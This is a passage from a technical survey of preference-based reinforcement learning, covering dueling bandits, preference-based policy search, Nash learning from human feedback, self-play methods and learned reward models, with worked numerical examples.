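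The usual target is the *Condorcet winner*, an option that beats every other option more than half the time. There may be no such option, because preferences can form cycles (Bengs, Busa-Fekete and colleagues, 2021, *Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits*). But Busa-Fekete and colleagues prove, under mild continuity conditions, that if the system may pick a policy at random before each run, there is always a policy that no other beats.

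Yue and colleagues rule out cycles by assuming that the options have a true order and that win rates fit this order. If A is better than B and B is better than C, then A's margin over C is at least as large as either of the other two margins and no larger than their sum. The Bradley–Terry model meets these conditions, but so do other models, so this is a weaker assumption about the rater than Bradley–Terry.

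Regret adds up as before, but with win rates in place of scores. If Δ(b) is the probability that the best option beats option b, minus one half, then

$$\text{Regret}_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \left( \Delta(b_t) + \Delta(b'_t) \right)$$

If the best policy beats one option 60% of the time and another 80% of the time, comparing those two options adds (0.6 − 0.5) + (0.8 − 0.5) = 0.4 to the regret. Comparing the best policy with itself adds nothing, and the algorithm does this once it has selected that policy.

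Their algorithm, Interleaved Filter, starts with a random option as the candidate and compares it with each of the others in turn, one comparison at a time. It drops any option that the candidate has beaten with enough confidence. When some option beats the candidate with enough confidence, that option becomes the new candidate. The algorithm then also drops every option that was merely behind the old candidate, since an option that trails the loser is very unlikely to be better than the winner. The expected regret is at most of the order of

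$$\frac{K}{\Delta_{\min}} \log T$$

where Δ_min is the best option's margin over the second best. Yue and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can improve on this by more than a constant factor.

The bound grows as the gap shrinks because the number of comparisons needed rises faster than the regret per comparison falls. When the gap falls from 0.1 to 0.01, each comparison with the second-best option adds a tenth as much regret, but the table shows that identifying the better option takes a hundred times as many comparisons. The regret therefore rises tenfold, from about 185 × 0.1 = 18.5 to about 18,445 × 0.01 = 184. The log T appears because a wrong final choice would add regret in every remaining round, so a longer horizon requires more confidence.

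However, the number of rounds limits the regret. If the margin is 0.001 and there are only 1,000 rounds, using the second-best option throughout gives a regret of 2. Theorists therefore also prove bounds that don't depend on the gaps, and these typically grow as a root of T, as Bengs and colleagues explain. For training in a simulator, the number of comparisons usually matters more than the regret, and that number grows with the *square* of 1/Δ. It makes little sense to pay for 18,000 answers to separate two policies that a rater can hardly tell apart.

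Early elimination saves many comparisons when most of the options are clearly worse. Suppose the candidate is the best of ten policies, and it wins 60% of comparisons against one rival, 70% against three and 80% against five. By the table, it eliminates all nine after 185 + 3 × 47 + 5 × 21 = 431 comparisons. Checking the result after every answer creates more chances for a wrong elimination due to luck, so the algorithm needs wider margins of error. With the correction that Busa-Fekete and colleagues use, a limit of 1,000 comparisons per pair and a 5% chance of any error, the total rises to about 1,760. That is still around a tenth of the 16,900 needed to test every pair with the same overall confidence.

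A poor first candidate adds matches, but Yue and colleagues prove that the expected number of matches grows only in proportion to K, while the number of pairs grows with K². An ordinary knockout tournament can have much higher regret, because if three bad options of nearly equal quality meet early, it has to finish their match. Interleaved Filter abandons such a match as soon as a better option beats the candidate.

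### Racing policies against each other

A bandit algorithm needs a list of options, but a policy with adjustable parameters has infinitely many versions, so another method has to propose which ones to compare. *Hoeffding and Bernstein Races for Selecting Policies in Evolutionary Direct Policy Search* (Heidrich-Meisner and Igel, 2009) used evolutionary search for this in ordinary reinforcement learning. The search generates a batch of policies, keeps the best few, and generates the next batch around them. Because rewards vary from run to run, it selects the best few with a *race*, which runs each policy repeatedly until the results show with enough confidence whether that policy is among them.

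Busa-Fekete and colleagues noticed that the evolutionary step never uses the rewards themselves, only the order of the candidates. They could therefore replace the rewards with comparisons, first in a 2013 workshop paper, *Preference-based Evolutionary Direct Policy Search*, and then in the fuller 2014 version. In their main experiment, each generation has seven policies and keeps three. The race goes as follows:

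1. Run every policy that is still in contention once more.
2. Compare the new runs with the rivals' runs, and update the win rate for each pair.
3. Put a Hoeffding interval around each win rate, and treat a pair as settled once its interval excludes 50%.
4. Select or discard policies whose place is no longer in doubt. Leaving cycles aside, a policy that has clearly beaten four of its six rivals is sure of a place in the top three, and one that has clearly lost to three is out.
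5. Stop when every place is settled or the policies reach a limit on runs.

The race ranks policies by how many rivals they beat, which gives an order even if the preferences form a cycle. The evolutionary step then shifts towards the three selected policies and draws seven new ones. If the limit on runs is high enough, the race selects the right policies with a chosen probability, and the number of runs it needs grows as 1/gap². The proof covers only a single race, and Busa-Fekete and colleagues leave open whether the whole search converges on a good policy.

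In practice, the races gave much weaker guarantees than the theorem suggests. The limit started at three runs per policy, rose by a quarter after an unfinished race, and never exceeded 100. With seven policies and the 20% error allowance used in the experiment, the basic formula settles a pair after 100 runs only if the win rate is above about 73%. Leaving closer pairs undecided may do little harm, since a later generation can correct a poor selection, and Busa-Fekete and colleagues suggest that weaker guarantees might even make the whole search more efficient.

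They first tested the race on its own, using artificial data, with the task of choosing the best five of ten options. It usually needed fewer draws from the options than a race that used the actual numbers, and its accuracy was similar or better. They attribute this to the statistical efficiency of win rates. Another likely reason is that Hoeffding intervals widen with the range of possible values. The value of a comparison always lies between 0 and 1, whereas the numeric race had to assume a range of 8 for one dataset.

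In the main experiment, the cancer problem, a policy set the monthly dose of a drug for six months, based on a simulated patient's tumour size and the drug's toxicity so far. A higher dose shrank the tumour but made the patient sicker. A program compared the patients by a fixed rule. A survivor beat a patient who died, and two patients who died were incomparable. One survivor beat another only by doing at least as well on both worst toxicity and final tumour size. Each method had 10,000 training runs. The team then tested the resulting policies on 300 new simulated patients, and repeated the whole process 100 times.

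No other method in the comparison did better on both toxicity and tumour size. But under the simulator's first settings, fewer than one patient in five survived, so well over half of the pairs compared two patients who died, which gave the algorithm little information. SARSA, a standard method that learns from a hand-written reward, improved fastest. After the team changed the simulator so that more patients lived, the comparison-based methods had the best survival rates, although they scored no better on the hand-written reward than random or constant doses. Busa-Fekete and colleagues conclude that the reward did not express the real aim. That seems right, but the result is also to be expected, because the comparison rule puts survival first and the reward gives death a finite penalty of 60.

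The experiment counted runs, but the number of comparisons would be far higher. After n runs of each policy, every run of one is compared with every run of the other, for a total of n² comparisons per pair of policies. The Hoeffding guarantee depends only on n, because the comparisons reuse the same runs. A program can make the extra comparisons with very little computation. A person would have to make up to three million comparisons for 10,000 runs at 100 per policy. If each run were compared with only one run of each rival policy, the total would still be up to 30,000, and the formal guarantee would be the same.

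### Answers that apply to only one pair

The larger problem, as Wirth and colleagues note, is that the method cannot reuse its comparisons for new policies. When the evolutionary step draws seven new policies, all 21 pairs need new comparisons. At 185 per pair, a generation takes 3,885 comparisons and fifty generations take about 194,000, whereas Christiano and colleagues taught Hopper to backflip with 900. Early elimination reduces the number of comparisons per generation but not the number of generations. It also helps less as training goes on, because the policies become more similar and their win rates approach 50%.

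One way to reduce the number of comparisons is to use answers about one policy to help evaluate others. Yue and colleagues point to a version of the dueling bandit problem in which the options vary along continuous parameters and the algorithm improves them by gradient descent, so it never has to compare two fixed options until one is clearly better. *Versatile Dueling Bandits* (2022) lists later extensions to infinitely many options. But this approach works only if similar policies have similar win rates, an assumption about the task that isn't needed when simply counting each policy's wins. When answers are costly, Busa-Fekete and colleagues propose training a model on the answers so far and using it in place of the rater for some of the questions. That would require fewer human comparisons, but the method would then need a model of the rater, which it otherwise avoids.

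This problem doesn't arise when the policies stay fixed, as they do in evaluation. *RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025) ranked seven robot-control policies using 612 comparisons made at seven universities. For each comparison, an evaluator chose a task, ran two policies on it from closely matched starting conditions, and recorded which did better, without knowing which policies they were. *RobotArena ∞* (2025) describes a similar procedure with videos of simulated robots, and reports that evaluators answered more accurately when they had to write down their reasons.

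Even in evaluation, counting wins for each pair of policies takes many comparisons. The 612 comparisons average 29 per pair, which is enough to identify the better policy at 95% confidence only if it wins more than about 75% of the time. Atreya and colleagues instead fitted an extended Bradley–Terry model, which uses all the answers together to estimate each policy's overall ability. The standard model treats all comparisons as made under the same conditions, but a task that is too easy or too hard for both policies provides little information about either. They therefore added terms for the difficulty of different kinds of task and for each policy's particular strengths, and estimated these from the answers too. To check the ranking, they also ran all seven policies on every task, for a total of 4,284 runs. The ranking from the pooled comparisons was closer to the ranking from these runs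 than one from a conventional evaluation at a single site.

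## Learning to predict which option is preferred

A preference model predicts how likely the rater is to prefer one option to another. It can reuse answers that policy ranking has to discard, and after training on some pairs, it can predict the preference for a pair that nobody has compared. A reward model can do this too, but it gives each option a single number, which constrains its predictions. If a Bradley–Terry model learns that A beats B two times in three and that B beats C two times in three, it has to predict that A beats C four times in five. A preference model can instead learn that C usually beats A, if that is how people answer.

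*Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning: A Formal Framework and a Policy Iteration Algorithm* (Fürnkranz, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2012) adds a practical argument for predicting which of two actions is better. A system can choose an action without knowing exact values, so learning them is unnecessary work. But if it learns only which action is best, it has no guide to which alternatives are worth trying. Pairwise predictions are enough to rank all the actions.

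### Voting over actions

Their method, *preference-based approximate policy iteration*, learns to rank the available actions in each state, a task known as *label ranking*. It starts with a random policy and repeats these steps:

1. Sample a set of states.
2. From each state, run the simulator several times with each action as the first step, following the current policy afterwards.
3. For each pair of actions, compare the runs that began with one action with the runs that began with the other. If one action does clearly better, record it as the preferred action in that state.
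4. For each pair of actions, train a classifier on these records to predict, from the state, which of the two is better.
5. Let the classifiers vote. Each one splits a single vote between its two actions, and the new policy takes the action with the highest total.

Suppose a patient can receive a low, medium or high dose. The classifiers give the low dose 0.3 of the vote against medium and 0.6 against high, and they give medium 0.8 against high. The total votes are 0.3 + 0.6 = 0.9 for low, 0.7 + 0.8 = 1.5 for medium and 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6 for high, so the policy gives the medium dose.

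In their first case study, on pole balancing and Mountain Car with 3 to 17 possible actions, Fürnkranz and colleagues compared their method with an older one that trains a single classifier to predict the best action. The older method learns from a state only if one action clearly beats all the others, which becomes rare as the number of actions grows. With nine actions, it could use 27% of the sampled states in pole balancing and 15% in Mountain Car, while the new method could use 78% and 54%. As the number of actions rose, the older method succeeded less often, but the new one did about as well. A version of the new method that used only comparisons with the best action also did worse than the full method, so the gain came from comparisons between lower-ranked actions.

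In this study, a program compared the actions by their average reward, so nobody had to answer questions. The settings ranged from 10 to 200 states and from 10 to 200 runs per action. With five actions, each state has ten pairs of actions. If a person had compared the runs one pair at a time, a single round would have taken 1,000 comparisons in the smallest setting and 400,000 in the largest. Comparing two random actions in each state worked about as well for a given number of recorded preferences, but it used more simulation, because running two actions from a state settles only one pair, while running five can settle ten.

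The second case study used the simulated cancer task that Busa-Fekete and colleagues later adopted, with the same rule for comparing patients. The training set had 1,000 simulated patients and four doses, which make six pairs. For each pair of doses in a state, the program compared ten pairs of runs and recorded a preference if one dose won significantly more often. If all ten comparisons had a winner, a dose needed at least eight wins to be preferred. On 200 new patients, the learned policy had a significantly lower death rate than any constant dose or random dosing. No random mixture of the constant doses did as well on both toxicity and tumour size.

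Each state therefore took 60 comparisons. Fürnkranz and colleagues don't report a total, but if each patient supplied one state, a round took 60,000 comparisons and the maximum of ten rounds took 600,000.

The classifiers generalise to states the system has not sampled, but not to later policies. The rater compares two actions, each followed by the current policy, so the answer may no longer hold once the policy changes. As Wirth points out in his doctoral thesis, *Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2017), the method discards its training data after every update. It also needs a simulator that can start from any state, and it learns only about the first action of each run, even though the rater watches the whole run.

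### Learning from the rest of the run

Wirth and Fürnkranz (2013), in *A Policy Iteration Algorithm for Learning from Preference-based Feedback*, also draw conclusions about later actions. Suppose the rater prefers one of two runs that passed through K of the same states and took different actions there. The method assumes that the choices in these shared states decided the comparison. Before the answer, each run is equally likely to have taken the better action in any shared state. A run's chance of being preferred is the share of these states in which it took the better action. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the preferred run took the better action in a particular shared state is then

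$$P(a \succ a' \mid s) = \frac{K + 1}{2K}$$

This is 100% with one shared state, 75% with two, and 55% with ten. With K states, the excess over 50% is 1/(2K) per state, so the total excess is always one half. The method spreads one answer over many states without adding any information. It can still save comparisons, because the older method would need a separate comparison for each state.

This assumption can be wrong. If a run lost because of a mistake in a state that the other run never visited, the method counts the loss against choices that had nothing to do with it. To limit this, the system follows its best current policy outside the shared states, but that policy is poor early in training. The two runs also have to pass through exactly the same states, which is common on a small grid but hardly ever happens with Hopper, whose joints have continuous positions and speeds.

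In a second paper, *EPMC* (2013), Wirth and Fürnkranz assume instead that every step of a run contributes about equally to its total reward. Suppose two routes to a goal take 10 and 14 steps, and they cross at a junction that comes after 2 steps on the shorter route and 8 on the longer. The rater prefers the shorter route, but from the junction it takes 8 more steps while the longer route takes only 6, so the turn on the longer route is better. A learner that gives every step the same penalty can infer this, while the earlier method would credit the turn on the shorter route.

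*EPMC* did better than the earlier method on pole balancing, Mountain Car and Acrobot. It learned somewhat more slowly than SARSA(λ), which learns from the numeric reward, but its policies were almost as good or better. Wirth argues in a thesis that many real tasks fit the assumption, including navigation with a fixed penalty per step. But Wirth and colleagues acknowledge that many others do not. For example, the landing of a backflip matters more than most of the steps before it.

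### The von Neumann winner

Cyclical preferences are the strongest reason to avoid scores, although neither of these methods requires preferences to be cyclical. A group can have cyclical preferences even if every member is consistent. Suppose one person ranks three policies A, B, C from best to worst, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. If each comparison goes to one of the three people at random, A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each with probability 2/3.

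With equal numbers of answers for each pair, the Bradley–Terry model gives all three policies the same score and predicts 50% for every pair. These scores give no reason to prefer any of the policies, and whichever one the system picks, another beats it two times in three. But the system can also choose among the three at random before each run:

| | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C |
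|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 67% | 33% |
| B | 33% | 50% | 67% |
| C | 67% | 33% | 50% |
| Even mixture | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The even mixture loses to none of them. A policy with this property is called a *von Neumann winner*. Formally, it is a policy π\*, possibly one that chooses at random, for which P(π\* ≻ π) ≥ 1/2 for every policy π. A Condorcet winner is also a von Neumann winner, but a von Neumann winner exists even when preferences form a cycle. It is the solution of

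$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi} \min_{\pi'} P(\pi \succ \pi')$$

This describes a game in which two players each submit a policy and the payoff is the win rate. When both submit π\*, neither can gain by switching policies, so the pair is a *Nash equilibrium*.

Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, use a similar cycle to argue that scores are also unstable. In their example, the population has three groups of nearly equal size. If a slight imbalance lowers A's win rate against B to 65.7% and raises B's against C and C's against A to 67.2%, B has the highest score. A system that maximises the score then always chooses B, although about two people in three prefer A to B. With the opposite imbalance, it always chooses A. The von Neumann winner hardly changes. In the first case, it chooses A and B 34.3% of the time each and C 31.3%.

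The penalty for departing from the reference policy makes this contrast much weaker in practice. In the example, the fitted scores of B, C and A are only about 0.02, 0 and −0.02. With β = 0.1 and a reference policy that chooses each option equally often, the best policy under these scores chooses B about 40% of the time, C 33% and A 27%. It would almost always choose B only if β were far smaller.

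*A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Swamy, Dann and colleagues, 2024) gives a simpler example. Raters are split evenly between two options, and a tiny error in the reward model makes the system always choose the same one. The von Neumann winner protects against cycles, but it doesn't solve this problem. If a preference model estimates that 51% of raters prefer the first option, the von Neumann winner also chooses that option every time.

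### Nash learning from human feedback

Munos and colleagues train one network that reads a prompt and two responses and predicts which response a randomly chosen person would prefer. Training a separate classifier for every pair of responses would be impossible, because a language model can produce a practically unlimited number of responses. To build the single network, developers can prompt a language model to compare two responses, then fine-tune it on human comparisons.

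Munos and colleagues expect a preference model to be easier to reuse as the policy changes. A response's score depends on which other responses it was compared with in the data, so new data can change all the scores, but the probability that people prefer one response to another doesn't depend on the other pairs in the data. With limited data, the model will still be less accurate on pairs unlike those it was trained on.

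The next step is to find the equilibrium. Their algorithm, Nash-MD, first mixes the current policy with the reference policy, then raises the probability of responses that beat this mixture:

$$\tilde\pi_t(y) \propto \pi_t(y)^{1-\eta\beta} \, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\eta\beta}, \qquad \pi_{t+1}(y) \propto \tilde\pi_t(y) \, e^{\eta P(y \succ \tilde\pi_t)}$$

Here η is the step size and β is the penalty weight, as in DPO. The symbol ∝ means the results are rescaled to add up to 1.

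In this example, responses A, B and C have the win rates in the table, the reference policy gives them equal probabilities, η = 1 and β = 0.1. If the current policy gives them probabilities of 0.60, 0.20 and 0.20, the mixture is 0.57, 0.21 and 0.21. Against this mixture, A wins 50% of the time, B 44% and C 56%. C does best because it beats A, the most common response. The update changes the probabilities to 0.57, 0.20 and 0.23.

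If the policy always competed against itself with no pull towards the reference, it could circle the even mixture indefinitely, with C growing at A's expense, then B at C's, then A at B's. With the pull, it converges. Munos and colleagues prove that, with suitably shrinking steps, its KL divergence from the equilibrium of the penalised game after T updates is at most 8/(β²(T + 1)). With β = 0.1, this guarantees a divergence below 0.1 only after about 8,000 updates, each using exact win rates for every response. Because the final policy itself converges, earlier policies don't need to be stored and averaged.

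*A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) proves that a related algorithm converges at a rate that depends on how far the preferences depart from a difference between two scores. If the departure is small enough, the error shrinks by a constant factor at each step. Doing without a reward model therefore takes less extra computation the more closely such a model could have matched the preferences.

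For a language model, the practical version samples one response y from the current policy and another response y′ from a mixture of the current and reference policies. It then applies ordinary reinforcement learning, using P(y ≻ y′ | x) − 1/2 minus the penalty as the reward.

On a text-summarisation task judged by a larger language model, the best of six mixture settings won 60% of comparisons against a model trained with a reward model, and the worst won 28%. A version that competed only against itself won 49%, and one that competed only against the reference policy won 15%. Munos and colleagues say the experiment doesn't show which approach is better, because the preference model and the reward model may have differed in quality and the team did not tune the methods carefully.

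### Self-play

Standard methods for finding an equilibrium train two policies against each other, which is unstable and takes twice the memory. Swamy and colleagues prove that one policy is enough. The game is symmetric, so two copies that start identical and follow the same rule would stay identical.

Their method, *self-play preference optimisation* (SPO), samples several trajectories from the current policy, has a preference function compare them in pairs, and rewards each trajectory with its win rate. With K trajectories, the reward is

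$$r(\tau_i) = \frac{1}{K-1} \sum_{j \neq i} P(\tau_i \succ \tau_j)$$

Four trajectories give six comparisons. A trajectory that beats all three others gets a reward of 1, and one that beats two gets 0.67. Any standard reinforcement-learning algorithm can then update the policy using these rewards. The reward is relative, so a trajectory that received 1 early in training may receive 0.3 later, when the trajectories it is compared with are better.

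The average of the policies from all T rounds is guaranteed to be within 2·Reg(T)/T of a von Neumann winner, where Reg(T) is the learning algorithm's total regret. If the regret grows with the square root of T, halving this bound takes four times as many rounds.

Swamy and colleagues tested SPO on simulated control tasks. When the preferences came from a consistent reward, SPO learned more efficiently than a method that repeatedly retrained a reward model, and the two performed about equally well when some answers were flipped at random. SPO also learned to maximise the reward in the first three quarters of a run without exceeding a limit in the last quarter, a goal that can't be expressed as a sum of rewards for individual steps. When the preferences formed a cycle, SPO found the von Neumann winner, while the reward-model method always settled on a single option. But the comparisons came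 from programs that could answer throughout training, so the results don't show how many human answers SPO would need.

*Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment* (2024) adapts the idea to language models under almost the same name, SPPO. Its update fits each response's probability to a target:

$$\min_\pi \left( \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_t(y \mid x)} - \eta \left( \hat{P}(y \succ \pi_t \mid x) - \tfrac{1}{2} \right) \right)^2$$

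With η = 1, a response that wins 70% of its comparisons should become e^0.2 ≈ 1.22 times as probable as before, and one that wins 30% should become 0.82 times as probable. SPPO, unlike DPO, gives each response its own target, so its loss penalises a fall in the winner's probability.

*REBEL* (2024) instead fits the difference between two responses' results when each is compared with a third. It can use single yes-or-no answers in place of estimated probabilities, which matters when people give the answers directly. *Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026) extends Nash methods to image generators that turn noise into a picture over many steps. It assumes that people's preferences depend only on the finished picture, and adds a penalty that keeps each new policy close to the previous one.

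### What it costs to drop the score

Without scores, answers about some pairs are less informative about others. A Bradley–Terry model of 100 options has 99 score differences to estimate, and together they determine the win rate of every pair. Without a common scale, each of the 4,950 pairs has a separate win rate to estimate. At 185 comparisons per pair, the number needed to tell 60% from 50% in the earlier example, this would take about 916,000 comparisons. A neural network avoids most of these comparisons by treating similar pairs alike, but it then relies on an assumption about which pairs are similar.

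The convergence proofs don't establish how many human answers are enough. As Kaufmann and colleagues note, the analysis by Munos and colleagues takes the preference model as known, so its T counts policy updates rather than human answers. In practice, people answer a fixed set of questions, and developers train the preference model on those answers, then use its predictions in place of human answers for the rest of training. Munos and colleagues suggest that optimising preferences directly could prevent a policy from exploiting a flawed reward, but a policy can also exploit a flawed preference model, for example by writing longer responses if the model wrongly predicts that people prefer them.

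The extra machine comparisons require more computation. A reward model scores K responses in K evaluations, while comparing every pair takes K(K − 1)/2. For 5 responses to a prompt, that means 10 evaluations instead of 5, and each one processes two responses. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) describes SPPO as comparing every pair.

*Inference-Time Nash Alignment* (2026) leaves the language model unchanged and compares responses each time a user asks a question. The system samples N responses from the reference policy, uses a preference model to compare every pair, and draws its answer from an equilibrium mixture calculated from those comparisons. With 64 responses, the preference model has to compare 2,016 pairs, whereas a reward model would compute 64 scores. Solving for the equilibrium exactly takes time that grows roughly as N^3.5. The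 paper replaces the exact solution with a series of simple updates that have an error guarantee of the same order, but the number of comparisons still grows as N².

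## Learning a reward model and optimising it

A reward model is a function, learned from the rater's answers, that can score any behaviour, including behaviour nobody has compared. Reinforcement learning needs far more judgements than a person can give. In the Atari experiments of Christiano and colleagues, one training run lasted 50 million steps, or more than 900 hours of play. The 5,500 comparisons for a game covered about five hours of footage, or 0.55% of the steps. The reward model scored the rest, and a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm could use those scores like any other reward.

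Wirth and colleagues add that a reward is often simpler than the behaviour that earns it, because it does not depend on how the environment responds to actions. This makes it easier to learn and reuse. If Hopper gets a heavier leg, it needs a new policy for backflips, but the reward for a backflip can stay the same. The drawback is that the policy optimises the reward model's mistakes along with the rater's preferences.

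### Linear scores

The simplest reward model describes each trajectory by a few numbers, called *features*, and adds them up with weights. Suppose a run of Hopper has two features, the share of time it spends upright and the distance it moves forward in metres. Its score is

$$U(\tau) = w_1 \times \text{upright} + w_2 \times \text{distance}$$

and the learner has to find w₁ and w₂. Doubling both weights leaves the order of all trajectories unchanged, so only their ratio and signs matter. Each candidate is then a direction on a sheet of paper, with w₁ on the horizontal axis and w₂ on the vertical one.

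Run A has features (0.8, 0.2) and run B has (0.3, 0.6). If the rater prefers A, then 0.8w₁ + 0.2w₂ must be greater than 0.3w₁ + 0.6w₂, which simplifies to 0.5w₁ > 0.4w₂. The boundary is a straight line through the origin, and only directions of (w₁, w₂) on one side of it fit the answer, so one answer rules out half of the 360 degrees.

The rater then compares A with run C, which has features (0.5, 0.7), and prefers C, which requires 0.5w₂ > 0.3w₁. Together, the two answers leave a wedge of only 20 degrees, in which a metre of forward movement is worth between 0.6 and 1.25 times as much as staying upright for the whole run. If she had preferred A, 160 degrees would have remained. If a question's line bisects the remaining wedge, either answer halves it, and ten such questions would narrow the full circle to about a third of a degree. With more features, the line becomes a plane or its higher-dimensional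 equivalent, and the number of well-chosen questions needed for a given precision grows roughly in proportion to the number of weights.

If every answer were a hard constraint, a single wrong one would permanently rule out the true weights. Most early methods therefore penalise weights that violate an answer instead of excluding them. A common choice is the *ranking support vector machine*, which applies a penalty equal to the shortfall whenever the preferred trajectory scores less than 1 above the rejected one. The penalty is 0.7 for a gap of 0.3, 3 for a gap of −2, and zero for a gap of 1 or more. A second penalty on large weights stops the learner from reaching a gap of 1 simply by scaling up every weight.

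### Asking about the most promising trajectory

Riad Akrour, Marc Schoenauer and Michèle Sebag developed this approach between 2011 and 2014 for swarm robotics. In that setting, a person may recognise when the whole swarm behaves well but cannot write a reward for a single robot or demonstrate what it should do. In their first method, the robot shows one new trajectory at a time, and the expert says whether it is better than the best one so far. The learner then updates its weights and searches for another policy to demonstrate.

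The method needs no hand-designed features. It groups the robot's sensor and motor readings into clusters and describes a trajectory by the share of time spent in each. The scores apply to this description because preferences are very hard to learn from the parameters of a neural-network policy, where small changes can completely change the policy's behaviour.

Clusters that no demonstration has visited get a weight of zero, so the learned score gives the robot no reason to try anything new. The 2011 version added a bonus for policies that visited different states from earlier ones. Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2012), in *APRIL*, replaced the bonus with a rule for choosing the next trajectory, the *expected utility of selection*:

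$$\text{EUS}(\tau) = \mathbb{E}_{w}\left[ \max\left( U_w(\tau),\, U_w(\tau^*) \right) \right]$$

Here τ\* is the best trajectory so far, and the average runs over all weights w that fit the answers. The formula takes the maximum because the expert will keep whichever of the two trajectories she prefers.

Suppose two sets of weights are still possible and equally likely, and the best trajectory so far scores 5 under both. The learner can show the expert one of three candidates:

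| Candidate | Score under first weights | Score under second weights | Average score | Expected utility of selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 5.5 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| Close | 5.1 | 4.9 | 5.0 | 5.05 |
| Bold | 9 | 1 | 5.0 | 7 |

The cautious candidate has the highest average score, but the expert would prefer it under all the possible weights, so her answer would give the learner no information. Her answer about either of the other candidates would show which weights are right, so a rule that only aims to halve the set of possible weights would rank those two equally. The expected utility of selection is highest for the bold candidate, because the expert gains 4 if it is better than the old trajectory and keeps the old trajectory if it isn't.

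Astudillo, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *qEUBO*, later gave this kind of rule a firmer basis by proving that, when answers contain no errors, a learner that looks one question ahead chooses optimally if it picks the set of options whose best member has the highest expected utility. Akrour and colleagues use the same quantity for two options, but always keep the current best as one of them.

Averaging over every possible set of weights is intractable when there are many clusters. Akrour and colleagues therefore fit two support vector machines for each candidate trajectory, one as if the expert had preferred it and one as if she had preferred the old trajectory. Each machine provides a single set of weights to represent all those consistent with that preference, and a rough estimate of how likely they are. In an artificial test with 10 to 100 dimensions, this worked about as well as averaging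 over 10,000 sampled sets of weights, though its advantage over asking random questions shrank as the number of dimensions rose.

They then tested the full method on Mountain Car and on a version of the simulated cancer problem, with neural-network policies of 37 and 397 parameters. In both tasks, after about 15 comparisons, it performed as well as *inverse reinforcement learning*, which infers a reward from an expert's demonstration and so starts with a good trajectory. Ordinary evolutionary search, which could not generalise from earlier answers, never reached that level.

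A program gave all the answers and never made a mistake. Fifteen comparisons also required many more than fifteen runs, because the learner searched through policies in simulation before each question. In later work, *Interactive Robot Education*, Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag allow for an expert who errs or loses interest. According to Wirth and colleagues, the noise model assumes that the expert is always right when the gap between two scores exceeds some threshold. Below it, her chance of being right falls linearly to 50% as the gap shrinks to zero. With a threshold of 2, a gap of 1 gives 75%. The threshold is unknown, so the learner averages over its possible values. *Programming by Feedback* (2014) also estimates how competent the user is, and reports that a handful of interactions is enough. In *On-board Robot Interactive Training*, the group also tried the approach on a small real robot,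 the e-puck.

### Forty comparisons or two million

Wirth and colleagues report that typical methods up to 2017 needed 5 to 40 comparisons to find an optimal policy on toy control tasks such as Mountain Car and pole balancing. They also describe a chess program that needed 2.12 million comparisons for its best results, although it learned a linear score with only 15 features. By the geometry above, learning 15 weights should take dozens or perhaps hundreds of well-chosen comparisons from a reliable rater, so the number of weights cannot explain the difference.

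Much of the difference between the toy tasks and chess comes from the source of the answers. In the toy tasks, a program usually answered from a known reward, and many of the learners chose their own questions. The chess comparisons came from databases of professional games, in which human annotators had marked positions with symbols such as "slight advantage for White" or "decisive advantage". The learner couldn't ask about positions it was unsure of, and it had to cope with the annotators' errors. In a doctoral thesis, Wirth calls noise the most substantial problem with human preferences.

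The two figures also count different things. The 2.12 million comparisons were derived from the annotations, not made individually by people. If annotators mark ten positions as good for White and ten as good for Black, those 20 judgements produce 100 comparisons, many of which repeat the same information.

The learners also had different tasks. A toy-task learner only has to find one good policy, often from a fixed starting position, so it can ignore most of the behaviour it might score. The chess learner had to estimate the eventual outcome from any position, because the program chose its move by comparing the positions each move led to. Its best scoring function only approached the strength of a good hand-written one. Neither figure therefore shows how many comparisons a reward model needs in general. Wirth and colleagues warn that even results on the same toy task are usually not comparable,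 because papers change the noise, the features or the limits on actions.

### A neural reward model

Linear scores need suitable features, which are hard to list for a backflip or an Atari screen. Christiano and colleagues instead used a neural network that takes the observation and action at one step and outputs a reward. For the robots, they used a small network with two layers of 64 units, and for Atari, an image-recognition network that took the last four frames as input.

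Three processes run at the same time:

1. The policy acts in the environment, and a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts it to earn more of the predicted reward.
2. The system cuts segments from the policy's recent behaviour, selects pairs and sends them to a person.
3. The reward model trains on the answers collected so far, and the updated model supplies the rewards for the first process.

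The third process uses the Bradley–Terry loss. Suppose the model gives the three steps of one clip rewards of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, totalling 1, and those of another clip 0.4, 0.6 and 1.0, totalling 2. It predicts that the rater will choose the first clip with probability 0.27. If she does, the loss is 1.31, and training pushes the reward of every step up in the first clip and down in the second, with a strength of 0.73. Over many answers, a good landing gains reward because it appears mostly in chosen clips, while a movement that appears equally often in chosen and rejected clips is pushed both ways.

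If the rater marks two clips as equally good, the answer counts as half a vote for each, which moves their predicted total rewards closer together. The system discards pairs that the rater cannot compare.

A neural network can easily memorise a few hundred answers. To prevent this, the team held back about 37% of the answers from each model and adjusted a penalty on the model's weights to keep the loss on those answers between 1.1 and 1.5 times the training loss. The policy's reward is the average output of an *ensemble* of three such models, after rescaling to a common scale. The team used the models' disagreement to choose which questions to ask.

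The variance of the three models' predictions measures their disagreement. If the models give probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 that the first clip of a pair is preferred, the variance is high, and the human's answer will show which of them is wrong. If all three give 0.5, the variance is zero, and an answer would probably improve them little.

People are asked for comparisons most often at the start of training. In the robot tasks, a quarter of the comparisons showed an untrained policy, and the rate of new comparisons then fell gradually, to half its initial level after two million steps. The reward model needs to be reasonable before the policy is trained on it, and later needs answers about behaviour that the early policy never produced. For Atari, the reward model trained only on the latest 3,000 answers, so that answers about new behaviour carried enough weight.

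Christiano and colleagues also removed other sources of information about the task. Robot runs normally end when the robot falls, and a system could learn from this alone that falling matters. They therefore made the runs continue after a fall. They blacked out the score on the Atari screen for the same reason.

### Robots, video games and backflips

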